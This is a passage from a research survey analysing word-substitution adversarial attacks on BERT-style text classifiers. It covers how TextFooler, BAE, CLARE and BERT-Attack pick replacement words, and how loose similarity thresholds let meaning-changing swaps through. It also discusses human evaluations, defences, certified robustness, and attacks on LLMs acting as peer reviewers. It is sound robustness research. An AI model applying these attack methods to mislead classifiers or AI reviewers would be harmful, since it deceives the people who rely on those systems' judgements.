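BAE ranks words by importance as TextFooler does. It then hides the most important word, takes BERT's 50 most probable replacements, and drops any with a different part of speech from the original word. It uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) to remove candidates that make the sentence too dissimilar from the original, and chooses among the rest by the same rule as TextFooler.

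BAE can also insert words, by placing a gap beside an existing word and filling it. Garg and Ramakrishnan tested replacing only, inserting only, doing either at each position, and doing both. On the MR film reviews, replacing alone cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 85.3% to 44.1%, less than TextFooler, which cut it to 30.7%. Replacing and inserting together cut it to 19.2%.

The BAE paper suggests that replacement is weak here because the classifier was built from the same BERT that proposes the words, so those words may not affect it much. This can't be the whole explanation, since BERT-Attack also uses BERT to attack BERT classifiers and does better than TextFooler on most datasets. BAE's stricter filters probably account for some of the difference.

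### CLARE

*Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced CLARE, which hides words as BAE does but usually uses RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. It can replace a word, insert one, or merge two neighbouring words into one. CLARE finds the best edit at every position before deciding which to apply first, whereas BERT-Attack and BAE choose a position and then look for a word.

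CLARE also has no fixed number of candidates. A word z qualifies if

p(z | the rest of the sentence) > k and sim(original, changed) > ℓ,

where sim is the USE score for the text around the edit. *A Context-Aware Approach for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2022), which builds on CLARE, gives the thresholds as k = 0.005 and ℓ = 0.7. Since probabilities add up to 1, fewer than 200 words can ever pass the first test, and where the context strongly favours one word, only a handful will.

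Li, Zhang and colleagues removed each test in turn on AG News, a set of news stories sorted into four topics. Without the similarity test, the attack success rate rose only from 79.1% to 82.4%. Without the probability test, and with 200 randomly drawn words as candidates, it rose to 95.7%, and the attack introduced about four times as many grammatical errors. The probability test, which checks whether a word fits its context, therefore limited the attack much more than the similarity test did. The similarity test let through many random words that fooled the classifier.

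Neither test checks for antonyms. In one restaurant review, the writer said that having a new server "did not impact our service at all". CLARE changed "impact" to "enhance", which turned a reassurance into something closer to a complaint.

### What the settings let through

*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) lists the settings used in its experiments with TextAttack's versions of BERT-Attack and BAE.

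| Setting | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates for each word | 48 | 50 |
| Minimum USE cosine | 0.2 | 0.936 |
| Largest angle that allows | 78° | 21° |
| Words it may change | Up to 40% | No limit listed |

The attack keeps a fixed number of the highest-ranked candidates, regardless of how good they are. After "the United States of", nearly all the probability goes to "America", but the attack still collects dozens of other words. In "The acting was ___", dozens of adjectives fit well, and many of them are praise.

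BERT-Attack's minimum USE similarity of 0.2 rejects very little, because it applies to the whole text. Changing one word in a long review hardly changes the review's vector, whether the new word is a synonym or an antonym. According to comments in TextAttack's code, its developers chose the 0.2. An author of the attack had told them that the team used minimums of 0.4 to 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and 0 to 0.2 for datasets like MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. The team also applied these minimums only after the attack had finished, to discard poor results. The same author called the 40% limit on changed words "trivial", because most attacks need only a few changes. The limit allows two swaps in "This movie had terrible acting", though a single swap can reverse the sentence's meaning.

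The BAE paper gives a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8, but TextAttack uses 0.936. According to TextAttack's comments, BAE's code was based on TextFooler's, which left out a division by π. TextAttack corrects for this with 1 − (1 − 0.8)/π = 0.936. That formula gives an angular similarity, but TextAttack applies the result as a cosine. If BAE's code did contain TextFooler's mistake, it required two vectors to be within 0.2 radians (about 11°) of each other, which means a cosine of at least 0.98. The paper's stated minimum allows 37°, and TextAttack's allows 21°.

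These values matter little for short texts. As with TextFooler, TextAttack's version skips the USE check when a text has fewer than 15 words. BAE's original code lowered the minimum to 0.1 for such texts, which its author said amounts to almost always accepting them. The Amazon and Yelp reviews in the BAE paper average only 10 and 12 words. USE therefore barely constrained the attack on many of them, so the attack needed another way to exclude antonyms.

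### Removing antonyms with a dictionary

Both papers describe a filter for antonyms. Li and colleagues say they remove antonyms in sentiment classification because BERT "does not distinguish synonyms and antonyms". They use synonym dictionaries and cite the counter-fitting paper by Mrkšić and colleagues as the source. Garg and Ramakrishnan mention a similar step in an appendix, using the "synonym embeddings" from the same paper. Neither paper explains exactly how its filter identifies antonyms.

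This filter can't catch every antonym, because the counter-fitting lists give no opposite for most words. Li and colleagues admit in their conclusion that BERT's candidates are still sometimes antonyms or unrelated words. They also apply the filter only to sentiment tasks, although antonyms can be just as harmful in natural language inference. If "the door is open" becomes "the door is closed", it no longer supports the statement that the door is open.

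The most widely used implementations don't filter out antonyms. TextAttack's BERT-Attack forbids changing stop words or changing the same word twice, and applies the 40% limit and the USE minimum. Its BAE has a part-of-speech check instead of the 40% limit. OpenAttack, another open-source library, gives its BERT-Attack an optional word-similarity setting that is unset by default, and its BAE lists no such setting.

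TextAttack's BAE can change "The food was good" to "The food was bad", the swap that Garg and Ramakrishnan warn about. It skips the USE check because the sentence has only four words. "Bad" passes the part-of-speech check because it is an adjective like "good", and it is surely among BERT's top 50 predictions.

This affects how to read later studies. Hauser and colleagues tested both attacks on Yelp reviews, a sentiment task, without the antonym removal that the papers describe. The filter wouldn't have applied to their other dataset, AG News. Results may also differ between releases of the software. According to the current TextAttack documentation, BERT-Attack now uses 8 candidates by default because 48 made it too slow.

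### The authors' own human evaluations

Li and colleagues had three annotators label a shuffled mix of 100 original and 100 attacked texts each from IMDB and MNLI, and took the majority answer.

| Dataset | Correct labels, originals | Correct labels, attacked | Grammar (1 to 5), originals | Grammar, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 91% | 85% | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| MNLI | 90% | 70% | 4.0 | 3.6 |

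The attack lowered the annotators' accuracy by 6 percentage points on IMDB and by 20 on MNLI. Li and colleagues explain that the two sentences in an MNLI pair often share words, and replacing a shared word makes the pair harder to judge. The lack of an antonym filter on MNLI may also have contributed, as may its shorter texts, which give readers less context when a word is wrong. The annotators' "semantic" scores fell by 0.2 on both datasets. The unaltered texts also received these scores, so they presumably measure how much sense a text makes, not whether it kept its meaning.

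Garg and Ramakrishnan also had three annotators label the sentiment of texts from three sets of reviews. The annotators were correct on 90% to 96% of the originals, 84% to 85% of BAE's texts with replacements only, 79% to 84% of its texts with both replacements and insertions, and 79% to 83% of TextFooler's texts. USE, however, rated BAE's texts with insertions as closer to the originals than those with replacements only. Garg and Ramakrishnan take this as evidence against relying on USE to measure meaning.

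Judges compared CLARE's and TextFooler's versions of 300 news stories that both attacks had altered successfully. They found CLARE's version closer in meaning to the original 56% of the time and TextFooler's 16%, and otherwise had no preference. Even the closer version could still have been far from the original. The instructions told judges to ignore changed names and numbers, which helps an attack that turned "LOS ANGELES" into "Milwaukee NEXT". When judges chose a topic for each story, 68% of their answers for CLARE matched the original label, compared with 70% for TextFooler and 71% for the unaltered stories.

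Hauser and colleagues showed people single word swaps and asked whether each one kept the meaning, which none of these evaluations did. Their judges rated both BERT-Attack and BAE below TextFooler.

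## What happens when the constraints are set by human judgement

TextFooler, BAE and BERT-Attack all use similarity thresholds that their developers chose, sometimes with a coding error. In 2020 Morris and colleagues, in the paper that sorts constraints into four groups, asked readers where the thresholds should be. They tightened TextFooler's filters until readers agreed that its changes kept the meaning, and the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0–95.1% to 5.3–14.8%, depending on the dataset. A year later Hauser and colleagues had people rate single word swaps from four attacks. They concluded that nearly all successful attacks change the meaning and that BERT is robust, though the evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

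### Asking whether the meaning survived

Morris and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler on three sets of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and MR), and an LSTM with the genetic attack on IMDB. They drew 100 successful attacks from each set and collected ten ratings per text from paid crowd workers, who saw the original and altered texts side by side with the differences highlighted. The workers rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the pass mark was 4.

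TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70. Morris and colleagues suspect that TextFooler did better because it checks sentences with USE, although the two attacks also targeted different classifiers. The judges often disagreed, and on average the most popular of the five answers received only about five of the ten votes.

These scores are much lower than the ones in TextFooler's own evaluation, where judges rated its altered MR reviews 0.91 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues' judges gave TextFooler 3.37 on MR, which converts to 0.59 on that scale. The texts and the answer options differed, so the comparison is rough, but the wording of the question probably explains much of the gap. "The food was good" and "The food was bad" share a topic, a structure and all but one word, so a judge could reasonably call them similar even though their meanings are opposite.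 Amazon's crowdsourcing site offers a ready-made form that asks how similar two sentences are, and Morris and colleagues warn that it gives synonym attacks scores that are too high.

Hauser and colleagues point out that workers who have to compare two long documents with a few differences won't bother with the details. In their trial run, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning of a sentence, even though the question was clear, apparently because both words fit the same gap. Hauser and colleagues then added a note explaining the difference, planted test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch" or "help" and "hindrance", and rejected workers who gave strange answers. Morris and colleagues planted no test items, but they recommend using them in future surveys.

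### New errors and suspicious readers

Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source checker with thousands of hand-written rules. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's successful examples and 32% of the genetic attack's. Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, ran a similar check on attacks against RoBERTa and got 56.5% and 37.1%, respectively.

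Many of the errors are ones that people rarely make. These counts cover 3,115 attacked texts.

| Error | In originals | In altered texts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
| Wrong verb form after a word like "can't" | 25 | 328 | "i can't compares friday after next to them" |
| Missing "are" or "were" | 3 | 112 | "while we wanting macdowell's character" |
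| Verb that doesn't agree with "they" | 7 | 78 | "they does a ok operating of painting this family" |

The original text of the "lanky flick" example was "a grating, emaciated flick". Errors were more common in longer texts, which give an attack more chances to introduce one. TextFooler added errors to 61.2% of the Yelp reviews it attacked and 52.8% of the IMDB reviews, compared with 28.3% of the one-sentence MR reviews.

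Morris and colleagues tested non-suspicion only on MR, because its reviews average 20 words and judges can read them quickly. Judges saw a shuffled mix of original and altered reviews and guessed which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They caught 57% of the altered reviews and wrongly flagged 19% of the originals. Altered reviews therefore passed as real in 43% of judgements, which might be good enough for a spammer, but not for an attack described as imperceptible.

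### How readers set the thresholds

To find a threshold for word substitutions, Morris and colleagues showed people pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They grouped the answers by the cosine similarity of the words' counter-fitted vectors and chose a minimum of 0.9, which allows an angle of about 26° between the vectors. TextAttack's version of TextFooler requires only 0.5, which allows 60°.

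Morris and colleagues then fixed the word threshold at 0.9 and ran the attack with five sentence thresholds, from 0.95 to 0.99. For each setting, ten judges rated each of 100 altered texts. They chose 0.98 because the average answer reached "agree" there. This number isn't comparable with TextFooler's 0.878, because they also replaced USE with a version of BERT trained to score sentence similarity. Two encoders can give the same pair of sentences quite different scores.

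Finally, they added LanguageTool to reject any swap that introduced a detectable error, and called the result TFAdjusted. It uses the same search method as TextFooler, so any change in its success rate comes from the constraints.

| Dataset | Meaning score, TextFooler | Meaning score, TFAdjusted | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
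| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

(The paper gives TextFooler's success rate on MR as 91.1% in a separate comparison of search methods, but doesn't explain the difference.) Judges also found TFAdjusted's reviews harder to spot, guessing correctly 58.8% of the time.

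Morris and colleagues define a change as meaning-preserving when its own average score reaches 4, but they chose the sentence threshold by averaging scores over 100 texts. Texts that score above 4 can offset others that score below it, so the 5.3–14.8% still includes attacks that readers would reject.

The paper prints ten randomly chosen attempts on MR. TextFooler succeeded on nine of them and TFAdjusted on one. At least three of TextFooler's successes reverse one of the reviewer's judgements. One is the change from "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" described earlier, which turned a complaint into faint praise. In two others, "beautifully articulated portrayals" became "terribly jointed portrayals", and a story that was "powerful enough" became "pompous enough". In all three, the classifier's label moved in the same direction as the new wording. TFAdjusted failed on these three reviews.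 Its one success changed "some clever bits" to "some clever traits", which slightly changes the meaning but is much closer to the original than TextFooler's "some clever smithereens".

### What made the success rate fall

Morris and colleagues removed TFAdjusted's three constraints one at a time. Without the grammar checker, the attack's success rate rose by less than two percentage points on every dataset. Without the sentence threshold, it rose to between 22.9% and 45.0%, and without the word threshold, to between 52.9% and 87.1%. The word threshold therefore restricted the attack most. Without it, the attack succeeded on 74.6% of Yelp reviews even though the strict sentence threshold still applied, so a sentence score of 0.98 evidently allows many unsuitable words. The grammar checker, LanguageTool, misses many wrong verb forms, which weakens the evidence that checking grammar has little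 effect.

The genetic attack's search beat the greedy search by about four points under TextFooler's loose constraints. Under TFAdjusted's strict constraints, it succeeded on 12.0% of MR reviews, compared with 10.6% for the greedy search, but it sent the classifier about 4,432 queries per review, while the greedy search sent 27. Tightening the constraints lowered the success rate by about 80 points, far more than the few points gained by changing the search method.

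Morris and colleagues then used the attacks for adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the training data to try to make the classifier more robust. From 9,595 MR training reviews, TextFooler produced 7,382 successful attacks and TFAdjusted produced 825. The researchers added each set to a copy of the original data, kept the original labels, and trained BERT five times on each version. TextFooler's examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while TFAdjusted's slightly raised it.

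One would expect this if many of TextFooler's texts carry the wrong label, since a classifier that learns to call "terribly jointed portrayals" positive is learning something false. But TextFooler also supplied nine times as many examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bad examples from the effect of too many. A fairer test would have used 825 examples from each attack.

Training on either batch did not make BERT significantly harder to attack. Alzantot and colleagues had also found no benefit from adversarial training, but Jin and colleagues had reported one. Morris and colleagues found that results varied widely between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, and they suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained one model per dataset and got a lucky run.

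### Rating one swap at a time

Hauser and colleagues looked at individual word swaps instead of whole texts. They attacked BERT classifiers for AG News topics and Yelp reviews with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which takes its replacements from WordNet and has no similarity filter. For each attack, they collected 100 swaps to show as bare word pairs and 100 to show inside an 11-word stretch of text. Ten workers rated each bare pair and five rated each pair in context. The workers rated their agreement that the swap preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (strongly agree).

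| Attack | Average, words alone | Average, in context | Swaps in context rated at least "somewhat agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

Every average score is below neutral. PWWS scores nearly the same as TextFooler before readers see the sentence, but its score drops by more than a point once they do. Hauser and colleagues explain that WordNet often supplies a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, such as "broke" for "poor" in a sentence about restaurant service.

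BAE did worst even though it had the strictest sentence filter of the four, so a high USE score doesn't guarantee a good swap. BAE also sometimes inserts one of BERT's word pieces. In an example from Mozes and colleagues, it changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the liest movies".

### From single swaps to whole attacks

Most attacks change several words, and a single bad swap can spoil the text. Hauser and colleagues therefore count an attack as valid only if all its swaps are acceptable. If q is the share of acceptable swaps and p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words, they estimate the share of valid attacks as

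P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) × qⁱ, summed over every number of swaps i.

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so an attack with one swap is valid 24% of the time. With two swaps this falls to 5.8% (0.24 × 0.24), and with three to 1.4%. When TextFooler attacked the Yelp training reviews, it changed about 16% of the words, or roughly seven words in a typical review. By this formula, about one in 20,000 seven-swap attacks would be valid.

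Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks preserve the meaning. The figure is slightly lower for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-Attack and around 1% for BAE. Their headline claim that 96–99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning comes from these estimates. They calculated the estimates by multiplication from ratings of single swaps, not complete attacks, and weighted each number of swaps by how often it occurs.

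Multiplying the probabilities assumes that swaps are independent, and Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't. They argue that the true share of valid attacks is probably even lower, for two reasons. First, readers are likely to be less forgiving when a sentence contains several changes, even if each would be acceptable alone. That seems right, although they didn't test it. Second, they note that most of these attacks choose a milder last swap, because when several candidates change the label, the attack can pick the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original. Suppose the first swap in a two-swap attack is acceptable 10% of the time and the last 38%. The average is still 24%, but both are acceptable only 3.8% of the time, whereas the formula gives 5.8%.

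The gentle last swap also has an effect in the opposite direction. In a one-swap attack, the only swap is the last one, so in this invented example the attack would be valid 38% of the time, not 24%. Short attacks account for most of the 4% because qⁱ shrinks so fast, so an error on them matters more than an error on long attacks.

Acceptable swaps may also cluster, because some sentences are full of words with good synonyms and others have none. In the extreme case, 24% of three-swap attacks would contain only acceptable swaps and the rest none. Then 24% would be valid instead of 1.4%, but about three-quarters would still be invalid. The exact figure of 96% is therefore uncertain, but it is fairly safe to conclude that most of TextFooler's successes changed the meaning, and safer still for the other three attacks.

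### Does it follow that BERT is robust?

Hauser and colleagues conclude that BERT is "a lot more robust" than research on attacks suggests. This claim is well supported, since success rates of 80–90% include many texts that shouldn't count as successful attacks. The titles of the 2021 version and the published paper, *Bert is Robust! A Case Against Word Substitution-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023), both open with the stronger claim that BERT is robust, which is harder to defend.

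One problem is that the ratings measure meaning, while the classifier only has to get the label right. Mozes and colleagues asked people to rate the sentiment of attacked IMDB reviews. TextFooler had fooled RoBERTa on 99.4% of the 170 reviews, but readers still assigned the original sentiment to 93% of the successful attacks (leaving out reviews they rated exactly neutral). In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies i ve ever seen" to "one of the neatest". The swap reverses the phrase's meaning, so Hauser and colleagues' judges would presumably have rejected it. But readers gave the altered review the lowest possible sentiment score, because the rest was still scathing. RoBERTa called the review positive, so the attack exposed a real error even though it failed to preserve the phrase's meaning.

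Mozes and colleagues wanted to learn whether valid attacks by word substitution are possible at all. They gave 43 people the same reviews, showed them RoBERTa's confidence after every change, and told them to preserve the meaning and grammar. The participants changed the classifier's label on 48.8% of the reviews, and readers said that 58% of those successes kept the sentiment, so about 28% of all the reviews met both conditions. People found the task hard and often broke the rules without meaning to, but they did find texts that the classifier got wrong.

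Strict thresholds also discard good swaps. In the invented vectors used earlier to trace TextFooler, "horrific" has a cosine of 0.90 with "terrible" and "appalling" has 0.80. A minimum of 0.9 only just admits "horrific" and rejects "appalling", which readers would accept. Hauser and colleagues make this criticism of Morris and colleagues, because their own judges had approved many swaps with lower scores. They tried TextFooler at several intermediate settings, comparing each altered text with the original so that small changes couldn't add up unnoticed.

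| Minimum word cosine | Minimum USE cosine | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

How robust BERT looks depends heavily on the constraint settings. Loose settings count unacceptable attacks, and strict ones miss acceptable attacks. TFAdjusted's rate of 5.3–14.8% has both problems, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on how often an acceptable attack exists.

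Some attacks still succeed under strict filtering. In the example that opens Morris and colleagues' paper, TFAdjusted changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films and buy...", and BERT changed its label. The plural is slightly odd, but the advice to skip the film is as clear as before, so the label should have stayed the same. Chiang and Lee found that TFAdjusted often makes swaps like this one. Different forms of the same word tend to have closer vectors than true synonyms do, so a high similarity threshold favours them, and many of the resulting sentences are ungrammatical. These attacks show that BERT is sensitive to word endings, but they provide much less evidence about synonyms. Chiang and Lee leave open whether valid synonym attacks exist.

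### The defence

Hauser and colleagues offer a defence as further evidence for their view. During training, they find the 40% of words in each text that most affect the classifier and replace them with random neighbours from the counter-fitted space, favouring the less similar ones. They train on both the altered texts and the originals. To classify a new text, the system makes eight versions of it, each with 40% of the words, excluding stop words, randomly replaced in the same way, and adds up the classifier's scores across the eight. On average, a given attack word is replaced in about three of the eight versions, and an attack that needs three particular words keeps all of them in fewer than two.

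| TextFooler's success rate | AG News | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| With the extra training | 52.4% | 29.8% |
| With the extra training and the eight versions | 3.9% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one percentage point. The result for the full system is probably too good, because TextFooler attacked the classifier alone and the eight-version step was applied to the finished attacks. A real attacker would query the complete system and adapt to its answers. Hauser and colleagues expect such an attacker would still struggle, but they didn't test this.

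The defence is also weak evidence that BERT is robust, because if extra training removes two-thirds of TextFooler's successes on Yelp, then ordinary BERT had a weakness that the training repaired. Hauser and colleagues would answer that the attacks merely feed BERT strange input. They found that the words TextFooler removed from AG News stories appeared a median of 736 times in the training data, while the words it inserted appeared a median of 18 times. Some of those rare words are nonsense in context, but a rarer word can still be clear to readers, as "horrific" is when it replaces "terrible". A classifier that fails on unusual synonyms will also fail on some reviews that people actually write.

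### Few attacks found, or none to find

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. On MR, TFAdjusted averaged 27 queries per review, and ranking the words of a 20-word review uses most of those. The genetic search was far more extensive and found only slightly more examples, which suggests that few remained within those constraints on that dataset, though some may have.

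*Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) defines a text's maximum safe radius as the largest number of swaps for which no allowed combination fools the classifier. A successful attack with five swaps proves that the radius is below five. Proving that a text is safe up to some radius means checking every combination within it, which is feasible only when the radius is small. A review with 40 replaceable words and four synonyms for each has 12,640 altered versions with one or two swaps, which a program could check one by one. With no limit on swaps, it has about 9 × 10²⁷ altered versions.

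Since nobody can check all of those versions, Yang and colleagues also test a random sample to estimate what share the classifier gets right. The estimate is within ε of the true share with probability at least 1 − δ if the sample contains more than ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) versions. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, 738 versions are enough, however long the review is.

On IMDB, the same BERT classifier was much more robust to random word swaps than to swaps chosen by a search. The search fooled BERT on at least 89.7% of reviews, changing 4.5 words on average. But for about 91% of reviews, BERT resisted random combinations of allowed swaps more than 90% of the time. Yang and colleagues assumed that their candidate words preserved the meaning, so the 89.7% figure is open to the same objection as TextFooler's.

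Other research tries to guarantee that word substitutions won't change a classifier's correct answer. *SAFER* (2020) calls a classifier certified robust on a text if it gives the correct label for every version that replaces up to R words with listed synonyms. This guarantee depends on the list. If the list contains words that reverse a review, a classifier can meet the guarantee only by getting the reversed review wrong. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) based its list on the genetic attack's substitutions, citing the attack's original human evaluation. It removed one cause of bad swaps by forbidding repeated changes to the same word, but Morris and colleagues' judges later gave the genetic attack only 2.70 out of 5. Hauser and colleagues noted in 2021 that some certification methods didn't yet scale to large models, and work on these methods continues, for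 example in *S-GBT* (2026).

### Later models

All these experiments used LSTMs, BERT or RoBERTa. The BERT model that Morris and colleagues attacked has 110 million parameters, which is tiny by later standards, so neither the 5.3–14.8% range nor the claim of robustness can be assumed to hold for newer systems without testing them.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, repeated the exercise on 19 classifiers with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted an attack as successful only if it left the correct label unchanged and a separate detector failed to flag the text as altered. GPT-4 judged whether the correct label had changed, with an estimated error of 10–20%. On MNLI, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL fell from 94.9% to 6%. Most of that fall must come from the detector, which they had trained on TextFooler's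 output. TextFooler and two other attacks changed the correct label in about 40% of cases on average, and removing 40 points from 94.9% would still leave about 55%. On AG News, the attacks changed the correct label in 11–32% of cases. This fits with Hauser and colleagues' much worse figures for preservation of meaning, because a swap that changes a news story's meaning often leaves its topic unchanged.

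Other work has turned to language models that follow instructions. *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?* (2023) reports that they are not. *PromptRobust* (2023) altered the instructions given to such models, after adjusting each word-level attack's settings to preserve meaning. Five volunteers checked 100 altered prompts and accepted at least 85% for each kind of attack they judged. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) used a language model to choose the replacement words, and both people and GPT-4 rated the results well above those of earlier attacks. The results of the last two papers suggest that acceptable word swaps are easier to produce than they seemed from the 2020 attacks.

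The older attacks are still in use. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack on scientific papers to test whether they could mislead language models acting as peer reviewers. In one of its examples, TextFooler's version of a sentence begins "The paragon can also be used", where the original surely said "model". BERT-Attack's version keeps "model" but has "explicit relation discovery" where TextFooler's has "implicit", so one of the attacks, almost certainly BERT-Attack, replaced a technical term with its opposite.

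## What automatic similarity and grammar checks let through

BAE had the strictest sentence filter of the four attacks that Hauser and colleagues tested, but readers rated its word swaps lowest. Part of the reason is that a sentence vector represents every word in the text, so replacing one word changes the vector only slightly, whatever the new word means.

### How little one word moves a sentence vector

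Suppose an encoder makes a sentence vector by averaging the vectors of the sentence's n words. Real encoders do more than this, so what follows is a simplified model. Each word vector has length 1, and the words are unrelated, meaning that any two of their vectors are at right angles and have a dot product of 0. The sentence vector is

s = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n.

Now swap one word for another that is unrelated to everything in the sentence, and call the new average s′. The two sentences still share n − 1 words. Each shared word adds 1/n² to the dot product s · s′ and every other pair of words adds 0, so s · s′ = (n − 1)/n². By the same reasoning, s and s′ each have a squared length of n/n², or 1/n. Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives the cosine similarity:

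cos(s, s′) = (n − 1)/n.

With 50 words, the similarity is 0.98, whatever the new word means.

Replacements related to the old word score even higher. If the new word has a cosine of c with the old one, the similarity becomes (n − 1 + c)/n. In the invented vectors used earlier to explain counter-fitting, "fantastic" started at a cosine of 0.75 with "terrible", and "horrific" at 0.60. As replacements for "terrible", they would score as follows.

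| Words compared | Unrelated word | "horrific" | "fantastic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.800 | 0.920 | 0.950 |
| 15 | 0.933 | 0.973 | 0.983 |
| 50 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 0.995 |

In this model, TextFooler's USE threshold of 0.878 on a 15-word window would accept any single swap, and a threshold of 0.98 would accept "fantastic" but reject "horrific". A second unrelated swap in the same window would lower the similarity with the original to 13/15, or 0.867, which is below TextFooler's threshold. A filter can detect this drop only if it compares the new version with the original. According to Chiang and Lee, BAE's filter compares each new version with the previous one, so it doesn't measure the total change.

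Words in a real sentence are somewhat related, which raises the scores further. If every pair of different words had a cosine of 0.1, swapping one word in 15 would give 0.975 instead of 0.933. But a real encoder processes words in combination, so a single "not" could move the vector a long way, though only experiments can show whether it does.

### Attacking the similarity model

In *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, John Morris attacked two similarity models. He calls an adversarial example first-order if it keeps the original text's meaning but makes the victim classifier mislabel it. A second-order example is one whose meaning has changed but which the similarity model still gives a high score, regardless of how the classifier labels it.

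In his opening example, the classifier has to decide whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". When two words were changed to give "Two women are standing down", the classifier correctly switched from "entailment" (the statement follows) with 99.8% confidence to "contradiction" with 99.9%. But USE gave the two versions of the statement a similarity of 0.93, so an attack that relied on USE would have counted the correct answer as an error.

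In the averaging model, replacing two of five words with unrelated ones would lower the similarity to 0.60. For the similarity to reach 0.93, each new word would need a cosine of more than 0.8 with the word it replaced. The high score therefore comes partly from the unchanged words outweighing the changed ones, but USE also seems to represent "men" and "women", or "sitting" and "standing", as similar in meaning.

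Morris wrote an attack that deliberately produces such examples by replacing words with their WordNet antonyms. In the main experiments, the attack succeeds if it changes at least three words while keeping the similarity score at or above a threshold ε. It rejects any replacement whose log-probability under the language model GPT-2 is more than 2 below the original word's; a gap of 2 means the replacement is about seven times less likely. A conventional companion attack on the classifier uses WordNet synonyms, with the same GPT-2 test and similarity threshold, and stops when the predicted label changes.

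Morris ran both attacks at many values of ε and plotted their success rates against each other. As the threshold loosens, the synonym attack should succeed well before the antonym attack does if the similarity model is good. The area under the curve measures this. Morris divides that area by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates to get a score between 0 and 1, which he calls the Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic (ACCS). For example, if the synonym attack succeeds at most 70% of the time and the antonym attack at most 30%, the largest possible area is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so a curve with an area of 0.105 scores 0.5.

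He compared USE with BERTScore, which matches two texts word by word using BERT's vector for each word in context. Each range below covers three victim classifiers. SST-2 is another set of short film-review texts.

| Dataset | ACCS, USE | ACCS, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.68–0.73 | 0.57–0.59 |
| SST-2 | 0.42–0.51 | 0.29–0.41 |
| MR | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.45 |

USE scored higher in all nine comparisons, though in one by only 0.383 to 0.382. The paper's abstract describes USE as effective as a constraint and BERTScore as nearly ineffectual. Its discussion is more cautious and says that neither scored especially high.

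Morris also found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones at any given point, and he suggests that most published adversarial examples may therefore be first-order. This doesn't follow, because the antonym attack needs three words with listed antonyms, and many short sentences don't have them. When the attack fails for that reason, we can't infer anything about how many bad swaps a synonym attack gets past the filter.

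### Synonyms of the wrong sense

Chiang and Lee asked how many of the replacement words in synonym attacks are really synonyms. They began with PWWS, the unfiltered WordNet attack.

WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. For "recommend", it lists "commend" under the sense of expressing a good opinion of something, and "urge" and "advocate" under the sense of pushing for something. PWWS pools the lists, so it can turn "I highly recommend it" into "I highly urge it".

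Chiang and Lee took 4,140 news stories on which the PWWS attack had fooled a BERT topic classifier, used an automatic tool to pick the sense of each replaced word, and sorted the 26,600 swaps. Only 20.2% were synonyms of the right sense, 75.4% were synonyms of a wrong sense, and about 3.8% were other forms of the same word. (An appendix table covering the same number of swaps gives 16.2% and 73.2% for the first two categories.) Stories averaged more than six swaps each, so few can have received only right-sense synonyms. To avoid cherry-picking, Chiang and Lee print the first and last successful attacks in the collection. In the first, "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides". In the last, "blood" became "lineage" in a story about a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood.

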